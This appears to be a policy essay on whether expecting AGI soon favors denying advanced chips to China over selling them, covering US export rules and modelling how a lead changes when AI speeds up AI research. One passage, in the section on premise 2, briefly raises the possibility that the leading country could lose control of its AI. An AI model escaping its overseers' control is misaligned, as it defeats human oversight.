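# Does expecting AGI soon favor denying chips to China over selling for global market share?

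## The chip export question and the terms needed to judge it

AI chips are processors built to do the calculations that artificial intelligence requires. American companies, especially Nvidia, design the best ones, and since October 2022 the United States has required a license to sell the most powerful ones to China. People in Washington have argued ever since about how tight the restrictions should be. Some want to keep China's AI companies short of computing power. Others want American chips and AI systems used as widely as possible, including in China, so that the world builds on American technology and pays American companies for it.

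Many participants in this debate decide the question by forecasting when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people, will arrive. They conclude that the United States should keep its chips from China if AGI is only a few years away and sell them if it is decades away. Whether the policy follows from the forecast depends on how chips turn into AI capability, how fast a sales ban takes effect, what the sales would earn and how China would respond. Judging this requires some knowledge of the hardware, a few terms and what the United States has done so far.

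### What the chips do and who makes them

A modern AI model consists of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, that together determine its output. To train the model, the developer runs enormous quantities of text, code and images through it and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch. For a leading model, this takes tens of thousands of linked chips and lasts weeks or months. Before such a run, researchers test their ideas on smaller models, and many of the ideas fail. A company with fewer chips can run fewer of these experiments. The finished model also uses computation for every answer it gives, and the total becomes large when hundreds of millions of people use it or when it works on a single task for hours.

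The same chip can usually do all three jobs, so a company has to divide its stock among them. A firm that is short of chips may still train a good model if it serves fewer customers or runs fewer experiments. The processing capacity used for all this work is usually called compute. Better algorithms can increase a company's effective compute without any new chips. If a new training method gets the same result from half the chips, effective compute has doubled.

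Nvidia designs its chips in California and owns no chip factories. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the chips. TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands sells. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor to supply data fast enough to keep it working. Nearly all of that memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

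Because there are so few suppliers, nearly all of them in friendly countries, Washington has leverage over China's access to chips. The suppliers also use American software, tools or components, and the United States claims authority over many foreign-made goods for that reason, under its foreign direct product rules. A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan with American technology may need an American license before it goes to a restricted buyer. According to the law firm Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), a December 2024 rule extended this authority to more items made outside the United States. American leverage is limited because China has its own AI chips, chiefly Huawei's Ascend line, and chipmakers that produce them on older machines.

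### AGI, timelines, leads and windows

An AGI could do the whole job of a tax accountant, from the first client meeting to the final filing, and nearly every other desk job. "Superintelligence" means AI far beyond that level. American official documents, however, now use "super intelligence" to mean simply artificial intelligence. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order, signed on September 29, 2026, to replace the older term. A footnote in the newest chip export rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), applies the change. The "advanced SI semiconductors" in that rule are the same AI chips as before, and the new name is not a forecast of when AGI or superintelligence will arrive.

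A timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date AGI arrives. For example, someone at the end of 2026 might give a 60% chance to AGI arriving within five years, 25% to the ten years after that, and 15% to later or never. This is a short timeline because most of the probability falls within about five years. But it still leaves a 40% chance that the person will have to live with today's chip policy for more than five years before AGI arrives, if it ever does.

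A lead is the number of months by which one country's best models precede another country's equally capable models. If an American company releases a model in January and a Chinese company first matches it in August, the American lead is seven months. How much a lead matters depends on the window, the period in which it could be turned into a lasting advantage. Suppose that AI begins to automate AI research, and that whichever country is ahead during the first year of this stays ahead permanently. The window is then that year, and a lead that disappeared before it began would give no lasting advantage, however large it had been.

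AI progress takes electricity, data and skilled researchers as well as chips. The binding constraint is the input whose shortage limits progress, so more of the others would help little. A restaurant with three stoves and one cook does not serve more dinners by buying a fourth stove. Taking chips away from a company hurts it most when chips are already its binding constraint.

The last term is fast following, which means reaching a rival's capability soon after it appears, by copying, theft or independent work. A common method is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A company might collect a million answers from a competitor's chatbot and train its own model to produce similar ones. Where fast following is easy, a lead shrinks even if the follower has fewer chips.

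### Four kinds of control and two markets

People often speak of "the chip controls" as one policy. The United States in fact controls four different things, under rules of different ages.

| What the United States controls | What a Chinese company loses | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| Finished chips | The chance to buy the best processors from Nvidia or its rival AMD | October 2022 and October 2023, relaxed for some chips in January 2026 |
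| Remote access | The chance to rent time on such chips in another country | November 2026 |
| High-bandwidth memory | A part that Chinese designers need for AI chips of their own | December 2024 |
| Chipmaking machines | The means to manufacture advanced chips at home | October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024 |

Controls on finished chips and remote access reduce the compute that Chinese companies can use now. Controls on memory and chipmaking machines reduce what China can make for itself in later years, which slows indigenization, China's replacement of foreign chips and chipmaking machines with its own. A government can choose any combination of these controls. For most of 2026, the United States was willing to license some fairly powerful chips for China while still restricting the machines China would need to make equivalent ones. Full chip denial is a policy of preventing Chinese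 companies from getting advanced chips, renting access to them, or getting the machines that make them.

The opposite policy, the market-share strategy, is to sell American chips and AI systems as widely as possible so that other countries, China included, build on them. A country can also refuse to sell to China while pursuing sales to countries such as Brazil, Saudi Arabia or Indonesia, and this is the stated policy of the United States. The government's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* lists a July 2025 order on exporting the full American technology stack, "from chips to models to standards", to allies and partners. The press release for the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), likewise commits the country to "promoting the global adoption of American technology"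 alongside keeping sensitive technology from being exploited against it.

An argument for holding the world market therefore does not by itself justify selling to China. Holding that market does conflict with denying China chips in one way, because a data center in Malaysia can buy American chips and rent them to a company in Beijing. The more freely American firms sell to third countries, the more compute China may get this way. Preventing this means giving up some third-country sales.

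### American chip rules from October 2022 to early 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and administers export rules, issued the original controls on October 7, 2022. It tightened them on October 17, 2023, after Nvidia had released slightly weaker chips for China that stayed within the first limits. BIS said both rounds were meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and its ability to manufacture them. On December 2, 2024, BIS added high-bandwidth memory and more kinds of chipmaking equipment to the controls.

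The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, just before leaving office. The rule would have put chip sales worldwide under a licensing system. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes its three tiers of countries. The top tier was close allies, and the bottom was China and some twenty other countries, most of them under American arms embargoes. Each country in between received a quota of computing power equal to roughly 50,000 high-end chips, which it could double through an arrangement with the US government. Chip companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and promised a replacement. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the replacement remained undefined for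 a long time, and exporters could not be sure which parts of the old rule still applied.

Policy on direct sales to China changed about as much. In April 2025 the US government in effect stopped Nvidia from selling the H20, a weak chip designed for the Chinese market, and that summer it let the sales resume in return for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a far stronger chip, to approved customers in China, and that the government would take 25%.

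The licensing terms were published in the Federal Register (2026), the government's official journal, on January 15. Until then the bureau had applied a presumption of denial, so applications were almost certain to fail. It now promised to review applications for the H200 and similar or weaker chips case by case. Whether a chip qualifies depends on its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. The H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The H20's is about 2,400. The January rule set the ceiling at 21,000 and added a limit on memory speed. The H200 meets these limits, but Nvidia's next generation does not, since the B200 has a TPP of about 36,000.

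Sales of chips under the ceiling must still meet several conditions. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips meant for American users. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Total shipments of a product, such as the H200, to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity shipped to US customers.

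That cap is generous in absolute terms. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that it would allow China about 890,000 chips, based on American purchases of just under two million H200s and comparable AMD chips in a year. The abandoned Diffusion Rule would have given a middle-tier country such as India a starting quota about one-eighteenth as large. The 890,000 figure is a limit, not a sales forecast, and Nvidia has since withdrawn from selling the H200 in China.

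The January terms applied only to exports from the United States to users inside China and Macau. The presumption of denial still applied to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, for example. Some confusion about such subsidiaries persisted, and on May 31, 2026 the bureau confirmed that advanced chips need a license if the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the buyer itself is. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) suggests that Chinese firms may have been able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licenses for 18 months, though Trump administration officials disputed that any gap had existed.

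### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Renting chips was a much larger opening, and it was legal. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could pay to use one in a foreign data center. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which the bureau concluded that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export. The bureau took the same view in 2014.

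On November 16, 2026, the government moved to end this. The timing had something to do with events at Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) reported that his departure sharpened worries about China renting Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. (Huang has since returned.) The rule took effect on November 19. It is an "interim final" rule, which means it already binds companies, but the bureau is collecting public comments until January 19, 2027, and may still revise it.

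Under its main provision, a supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere outside the United States if the supplier knows that the center will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. That is about 760 H200s, at 15,800 TPP each, or some 330 of the newer B200s. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on a comparable Nvidia chip. A cluster of 760 H200s would need roughly five months to repeat that run. The largest clusters now hold hundreds of thousands of chips, so the threshold is far below what a leading model takes today, but it is high enough to exempt small customers.

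An operator cannot avoid the license requirement by spreading the work over several buildings, because Morrison Foerster explain that the count covers "linked" data centers, meaning sites that share resources over a network and work as a unit. The requirement also applies when a data center bought its chips for another purpose and takes on Chinese customers later. The new provision does not cover high-bandwidth memory sold separately or commercial recommender systems, which pick products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. The Bureau of Industry and Security can still approve license applications, but it has committed only to reviewing them case by case, so the effect on Chinese compute will depend on how many it approves.

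Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a license, or they "face future export restrictions". In early December 2026, existing rental contracts can therefore still be running lawfully, and it is too soon to look for the rule's effect in what Chinese developers produce.

A separate provision now requires exporters to get a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government judges the risk of diversion to be unusually high. Companies headquartered in the United States and their subsidiaries are exempt if the shipments are reported, which must happen monthly according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company can therefore keep adding chips to its data centers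 in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. This helps the market-share strategy by protecting the foreign business of American cloud firms, but hurts it by making American chips harder to get for local companies that might otherwise have built on them.

The same document rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, eighteen months after the government had stopped defending it. The document did not cover data centers in the United States, because a chip that stays in the country is not exported. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, a December 4 analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, point out that a Chinese company may still build a data center in the United States and use it from China. They also expect more legislation and name two bills, the Remote Access Security Act (RASA) and MATCH.

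## Stating the argument from early AGI to chip denial

Written out in full, the argument from early AGI to chip denial has six premises:

1. AGI is likely within a few years.
2. Whoever leads when it arrives gains a large and lasting advantage.
3. Compute is what holds China back.
4. Denial reduces China's compute before AGI arrives.
5. The gains from selling come too late, or are too small, to outweigh this.
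6. No other available policy does better.

The conclusion is that the United States should deny China advanced chips.

The forecast in premise 1 sets the deadline for premises 4 and 5. If AGI is coming in 2029, denial has to reduce China's compute by 2029, and a benefit of selling that appears in 2035 comes too late. Premise 3 can be true even if China is short of other things as well, so long as its developers would progress faster with more chips. The "gains from selling" in premise 5 must include every cost of denial that selling would avoid, such as Nvidia's lost revenue and perhaps a faster Chinese effort to replace foreign chips. Otherwise someone could accept all six premises and still oppose denial because of a cost that none of them covers.

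### Why the conclusion needs all six premises

Together the premises imply that the United States should deny chips to China, provided the government should choose whichever policy serves the country best. If premises 3 and 4 are true, denial slows China down before AGI arrives. Premise 2 makes that delay very valuable to the United States, and premises 5 and 6 mean that nothing else the country could do is worth more. But the argument fails if any premise is false.

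Suppose an American official knows that AGI will arrive in December 2029 and must decide whether to license a shipment of H200s to Beijing. She cannot decide from the date alone. A Chinese company might match the American AGI in June 2030, and a six-month lead might be too short for the United States to gain anything permanent. Chinese developers might catch up by copying American models, in which case a few thousand more chips would hardly speed them up. Even if they do need the chips, they may have stockpiled enough to last until 2030. Nvidia might spend its Chinese revenue on research that lengthens the American lead by more than the H200s shorten it. And another policy, such as stopping Chinese companies from copying American models, might protect the lead better than denying the chips would.

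The argument does depend on AGI arriving soon, though. If AGI arrives in 2045, the effects of a Chinese chip shortage between 2027 and 2029 may have disappeared by then.

Because all six premises have to be true, the argument as a whole is less certain than its weakest premise. If someone gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all six are true is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Complete certainty that AGI is near would raise this only to 0.8⁵, or about 33%, because the other five premises would still be uncertain. Denial may still be the right policy, either for reasons outside the argument or because even a modest chance of avoiding a disaster can justify it.

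A short timeline also strengthens premise 5, because a chip company needs years to collect revenue, spend it on research and bring out better products. But it weakens premise 4, because controls take time to work too, and those on chipmaking machines take longest. If China cannot buy such a machine in 2027, the effect on its chip supply may not appear until 2029 or 2030.

Short timelines can even lead to the opposite conclusion. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that if timelines are short, "it's too late" for policy on chip production to matter. After other users replied, the author conceded that export controls on chips probably would matter, but still doubted that production policy would. These positions are compatible because the two kinds of policy take different amounts of time to have an effect. The sooner someone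 expects AGI, the more their case for denial has to rest on restricting finished chips and chip rentals rather than chipmaking machines.

### Who argues from early AGI to denial

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set out most of the argument in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He was responding in January 2025 to a Chinese model that came close to American ones at lower cost. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" most likely in 2026 or 2027, and thought that building it would take millions of chips, which American companies would have. If China could not get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time, and they might make the lead durable by using their AI to build better AI. If China could get them, he thought it might pull ahead, because it could direct more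 talent and money to military uses. He called well-enforced export controls "the only thing" that could keep millions of chips out of China.

This covers premises 1 to 4, though he hedged premise 2, writing that it was unclear whether American dominance would last and that there was "at least the possibility" of a lasting advantage. He also anticipated the objection that smuggling would defeat premise 4. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips, some of them probably smuggled, but he argued that hiding a billion dollars' worth of trade is far easier than hiding a hundred billion. His claim about "the only thing" supports only part of premise 6, because it rules out other ways of keeping the chips from China but not the possibility that a policy unrelated to chips would protect the United States better. Premise 5 is missing, since he did not weigh what American companies would earn from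 the sales.

Amodei addressed premise 5 in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), where he rejected the habit of treating AI as a matter of trade policy, in which a country aims to spread its technology around the world. He compared a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He had made a similar comparison in January, when he told an interviewer that selling the H200 was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*, 2026). If AI is that powerful, no amount of chip revenue could make up for losing the lead. He therefore derives premise 5 from premise 2, without estimating what the sales would earn.

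The argument therefore depends heavily on premise 2, and the comparison with swordsmen assumes a three-year gap. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published a month earlier, put the American lead at "at least several months" and said that better policy might extend it to between 12 and 24 months. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asked which capabilities the lead is in, how large it is, how long it lasts and how a slightly better model turns into military domination. He also asked why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh industry, energy and alliances. If it would not, American leadership when AGI arrives could be worth very little to Americans.

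The May paper argues from a date in much the same way. Anthropic expects transformative AI, by which it means something like a "country of geniuses in a data center", to have arrived by 2028. It calls compute the most important ingredient, cites estimates that the American advantage in compute is widening, and warns that the chance to secure a large lead may not last. It asks Washington to act against chip smuggling, Chinese use of foreign data centers and gaps in the controls on chipmaking machines. (The November 2026 rule has since dealt with part of the data center request.)

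In the paper, Anthropic expects a continuing contest that neither side wins for good, in which a country with slightly worse models could still gain the upper hand by putting them to use faster. This is weaker than premise 2 because it allows a follower to recover. Anthropic also asks the government to promote exports of American AI to the rest of the world, so it wants both to deny China chips and to hold the market elsewhere.

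Anthropic's representatives have made parts of the same case to Congress. Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder, spoke of a window in AI development and recommended stronger controls on computing power. Tarun Chhabra (2025) told senators that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. The word "controllable" makes this easier to defend than a claim that chips are all China lacks, because the United States can withhold chips but has no comparable way to withhold China's own engineers.

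Observers have attributed similar reasoning to the Biden administration. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) interprets the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule as an attempt to preserve a "decisive first-mover advantage", which is close to premise 2. Programmable Mutter's *America's plan to control global AI*, an essay critical of the rule, calls one of the beliefs behind it "the bet on AGI". The evidence is less clear for the first controls, from October 2022. Chris Miller, who wrote the history *Chip War*, traces them to a conclusion in the National Security Council that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. That is premise 3, which an official could hold without expecting AGI soon.

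### How closely timelines and policy views go together

The debate divides roughly by timeline. For *The AI Export Dilemma*, Winter-Levy (2024) drew on dozens of interviews with companies, academics and officials in the last months of the Biden administration. He found that a strategy of "control" was most influential among national security officials and analysts who expected AI to become dramatically more powerful in the near future. Support for "diffusion", the rapid spread of American AI abroad, came mainly from American businesses and from analysts with longer timelines. A third group wanted to trade access to chips for concessions. Winter-Levy called these groupings crude and noted that policymakers sometimes combine the strategies.

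His findings show who holds which view, but they give only limited support to the idea that the date of AGI should decide chip policy. His main subject was how freely to export to countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and someone who favored diffusion there did not necessarily want to sell chips to China. American businesses also have a commercial reason to favor exports, whatever they think about AGI.

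The two camps disagreed about both when and how AI would change the world. Advocates of control often expected sudden breakthroughs that would put the first country to achieve them far ahead. Advocates of diffusion sometimes compared AI to electricity, which took decades to transform economies and armies. Winter-Levy quotes the scholars Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who found that such general-purpose technologies have had "broad, delayed" effects on the balance of power. Someone who expects AGI in 2029 but agrees with Ding and Dafoe about what happens afterwards would accept premise 1 and reject premise 2.

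*US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a March 2025 brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, calls the timeline for transformative AI the "most crucial factor" in choosing a policy. If such AI arrives in two or three years, chip controls could limit how much of it China can run, even if China copies the models. If it takes a decade or more, China will probably have built its own chip industry, and the controls will have cost American companies revenue and sped up that industry's development. The brief quotes Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, who said the restrictions would help China win in the long term "unless AI does something in the short-term".

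Those two scenarios differ in their assumptions as well as their dates. The fast one assumes that the controls work quickly enough and that the number of chips China can run matters. The slow one assumes that China succeeds at making advanced chips and that American controls speed this up. Someone who doubts that China can make competitive chips by 2036 could expect AGI in 2036 and still favor denial.

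Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman also treat the date of AGI as only one part of the problem. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (*Foreign Affairs*, January 2026), they describe eight possible worlds, which differ in whether AI is heading for superintelligence, whether breakthroughs are easy to copy and whether China is really racing for the frontier.

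A belief in early AGI can also lead to policies other than denial. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for companies to improve their models more slowly. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that Amodei also asked Washington in that essay not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) again supported coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He thinks a slowdown and denial can go together. Others who share his forecast might decide that an agreement with China is worth allowing some chip sales. They would disagree with him about Premise 6, which their shared forecast does not settle.

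### The reverse argument for selling

Some people who don't expect AGI soon conclude that the United States should sell more chips to China. The Brookings commentary *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (February 2026) defends President Trump's decision to license H200 sales to China. It grants that a blockade might have made sense if superintelligence was imminent and required chips that only the United States had. Delaying China's chip development by a few years would then have let American companies reach superintelligence first and given the United States a permanent advantage.

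But the author wrote that AI scaling seemed to have "hit a wall" and that the leading models had become hard to tell apart. The Chinese company Zhipu had produced a model with comparable coding ability using only Chinese chips. Strict controls would therefore do little to hold China back, and they would shut American suppliers out of the top end of the world's largest chip market. The author concluded that the more relaxed policy seemed right.

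"If AGI is near, deny China the chips" does not imply "if AGI is not near, sell them". There may be other reasons to deny the chips, just as a patient without bacterial pneumonia may still need antibiotics for an infected wound. The second claim follows only if imminent superintelligence is the sole good reason for denial, or if the gains from selling outweigh the remaining reasons.

The Brookings author supplied some of what is missing by arguing that the controls were not very effective and that they cost American companies sales. The conclusion was also fairly modest, since it concerned only H200 sales under the January 2026 licensing terms. The author argued that without a superintelligence race, "the toughest possible" controls were no longer justified, which leaves open a wide range of weaker controls. The author did not examine whether the military and intelligence value of ordinary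 AI would justify the restrictions that the new policy removed.

The commentary's premise that AI progress had reached a plateau has not held up. In April 2026, two months after the commentary appeared, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find weaknesses in software and combine them into an attack on its own. According to Anthropic, the model helped developers fix more security bugs in the Firefox web browser that month than in all of 2025. In September, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI. By November, as Amodei put it, AI was surpassing human abilities "in domain after domain".

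This removes the author's reason for thinking that superintelligence is distant. It does not test the conditional in the title, which still matters to anyone who gives a substantial chance to a later date. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 can still argue for denial, but she has to ask whether today's controls would leave China short of compute then. An H200 sold in 2027 will almost certainly be obsolete by 2040. Chipmaking machines could matter for longer, because what Chinese factories learn to make in 2030 affects what they can make in 2040.

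Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter *Stratechery*, has recommended a policy along these lines because he expects a long timeline. According to ICLE, he would abandon the controls on finished chips because they encourage Chinese competition in an industry that the United States dominates. But he would strengthen the controls on the equipment that China needs to make its own state-of-the-art chips.

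The case for selling also needs its own evidence, and its advocates often make it without any AGI forecast. *Export Controls Chip Away US AI Leadership* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that the American market is too small to support globally competitive technology firms, which need worldwide sales to pay for their next generation of products. Nvidia had just reported a $5.5 billion loss from new restrictions. Jensen Huang's argument before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, did not depend on one either. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that the country is best served when the world's AI infrastructure "is built on American technology", and that America should always get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. If these arguments are sound, they have some force even when AGI is near, though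 the revenue would have less time to help.

### Reasons for denial that need no AGI

Several reasons for keeping chips from China would remain if AGI never arrived. Anthropic gives three of them alongside its forecast for 2028.

Cyber operations are the most persuasive example. Models can already find weaknesses in software, and whoever has the best model first can use it before others have repaired their software. Mythos Preview went to selected partners, so defenders could start fixing the bugs it found. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have had early access to a tool for breaking into American infrastructure. A lead of a few months is valuable here even if it brings no permanent advantage, because defenders can repair a lot of software in that time.

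Military use is another reason to deny chips to China. Anthropic writes that the People's Liberation Army already buys commercial Chinese AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. The same chips can serve a shopping website and an army, so it is hard to sell to one and reliably deny the other. The January 2026 licensing terms require buyers to screen remote users, but a company in China may have little power to refuse its own government.

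The third reason is surveillance. In Xinjiang, the Chinese authorities have combined facial recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring to control ethnic minorities. More capable AI could do much of the work that still requires human police and censors. This is a weaker argument for denying the most advanced chips than the other two, because facial recognition needs far less computing power than a frontier model and China can run it on chips it already has. The argument is stronger for systems that would interpret the messages of a whole population, because running large models on that scale takes a great deal of compute.

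These reasons can replace premises 1 and 2, but someone who relies on them still has to defend versions of the other four. If Chinese hackers can do their work with a stolen American model on a few hundred chips, denial will not stop them. The deadline is less strict, because denial that starts to work in 2030 could still hinder cyberattacks in 2031. But premise 5 becomes harder to defend, because a reduction in hacking is worth less than a permanent advantage in every field, and lost sales can more easily outweigh a smaller benefit.

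### What would support or defeat each premise

| Premise | What would count as evidence for it | What would make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AGI is likely within a few years | AI does longer and more varied jobs without help and speeds up AI research | Progress stalls for years despite more compute, or AI stays poor at large parts of cognitive work |
| 2. Whoever leads when it arrives gains a large and lasting advantage | The leader's AI improves its successors faster than rivals can catch up | Rivals catch up within months and lose nothing permanent, or the leader cannot control its AI |
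| 3. Compute is what holds China back | Chinese developers that get more chips produce better models sooner | Copying or better algorithms make up for missing chips, or another shortage matters more |
| 4. Denial reduces China's compute before AGI arrives | China soon has fewer usable chips than it would with sales, counting rented and smuggled ones | Stockpiles, smuggling, foreign data centers or Chinese chips fill the gap, or the controls take effect too late |
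| 5. The gains from selling come too late, or are too small, to outweigh this | Nvidia can sell the same chips elsewhere, and Chinese revenue would add little to American research before AGI | Revenue from China would lengthen the American lead in time, or denial has large costs of its own |
| 6. No other available policy does better | Limited sales, better protection against copying and an agreement with China each offer less than denial | One of these protects the United States better, or does so nearly as well at much lower cost |

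## Judging whether a lead of months would be decisive

Premise 2 is that whoever leads when AGI arrives gains a large and lasting advantage. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a belief among strategic planners that the first country to reach AGI will begin a "hundred-year dynasty". Such a position is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that one country is so far superior that it can overrule every rival and stop them from ever catching up. The best American models are only months ahead of the best Chinese ones, so anyone who accepts premise 2 has to explain how such a short lead could produce a lasting advantage.

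### Date, speed and lead

Whether a lead of months would be decisive depends on how fast AI is improving when AGI arrives and how far behind the second country is. Both are separate from the date AGI arrives, though people often treat them as part of the same forecast, and most published forecasts cover only the date. In October 2026 the Free Press Journal reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years. On November 25, according to Digg, his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. Both forecasts could be right whether a Chinese company matched the first AGI a month later or two years later.

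Whether a lead of months would be decisive depends more on how fast AI improves after AGI than on when AGI arrives. Suppose one analyst expects AGI in 2028, with China four months behind, but thinks that AI will improve steadily afterwards as new chips and power plants come into use. He has little reason to believe premise 2. Another expects AGI in 2045 but thinks that it will then do decades of research in a year. She has good reason to care who is ahead in 2045, even though every chip on sale today will be out of use by then.

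When AGI arrives is connected to how fast AI improves afterward. Many people expect AGI soon because they think AI will do more and more of the work of improving AI, which would also make progress fast once AGI arrives. Someone who expects AGI soon only because current methods keep working doesn't have that reason to expect a sudden acceleration.

### What faster progress does to a six-month lead

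If an American company is six months ahead of a Chinese one and both improve their models at the ordinary speed, the American company's lead equals six months of ordinary progress.

Now suppose the American company's newest model can do most AI research and makes the company's progress five times faster. The Chinese company needs another six months to build a model that good. In those six months the American company makes 5 × 6 = 30 months of ordinary progress, so its lead grows from six months of ordinary progress to 30.

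If the Chinese company then accelerates fivefold as well, the gap stops growing. The Chinese company now makes 30 months of ordinary progress in six, so it still matches each American model six months later. But during those six months, the American models are much further ahead in capability than they were before the two companies accelerated.

The same multiplication applies to any months that chip denial adds to the American lead. If denial adds three months, the lead grows by three months' worth of progress at the ordinary speed, or 15 months' worth if progress is five times as fast. The calculation is the same in 2048 as in 2028, though the date matters for other parts of the argument, such as whether the controls take effect in time.

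The gap is smaller if the follower accelerates sooner. Suppose the Chinese company steals the American model, or gets access to it and uses it for research, and accelerates after two months instead of six. By then the American company has made ten months of ordinary progress and the Chinese company two, so the gap has grown from six months to 14. At five times the ordinary speed, the Chinese company covers those 14 months in 2.8 months, which cuts the lead in calendar time by more than half. If both companies accelerate at the same moment, the lead falls to little more than a month. Anthropic complains that Chinese developers use American models to speed up their own research, so some of this may already be happening.

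Progress may also run into physical limits. Factories have to make new chips, utilities have to build power stations, and some experiments take months however clever the researcher is. Suppose the fast period ends after 12 months' worth of ordinary progress because further improvement has to wait for hardware. The American company gets through it in 2.4 months and then slows down. The gap reaches 15.6 months, but it shrinks back to six once the Chinese company finishes its own fast period.

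| What happens to a six-month lead | Largest gap, in months of ordinary progress | Final lead, in calendar months |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody accelerates | 6 | 6 |
| The leader accelerates fivefold and the follower does so six months later | 30 | 6 |
| The leader accelerates fivefold and the follower does so two months later | 14 | 2.8 |
| Both accelerate fivefold at once | 6 | 1.2 |
| The follower accelerates six months later, but each fast period ends after 12 months' worth of progress | 15.6 | 6 |

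The lead in calendar time does not grow in any of these cases. It would grow if the follower's acceleration stayed smaller than the leader's. For example, if the American company ran at five times the ordinary speed and the Chinese company only ever reached three times, the gap would widen by two months of ordinary progress every month.

### How much AI is already speeding up AI research

The best evidence on speed comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed eleven weeks of work inside the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the findings. METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving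 its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible explanation is that the index had understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the recent acceleration. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to such tests less than its competitors do.

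METR's staff guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that they were confident the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own.

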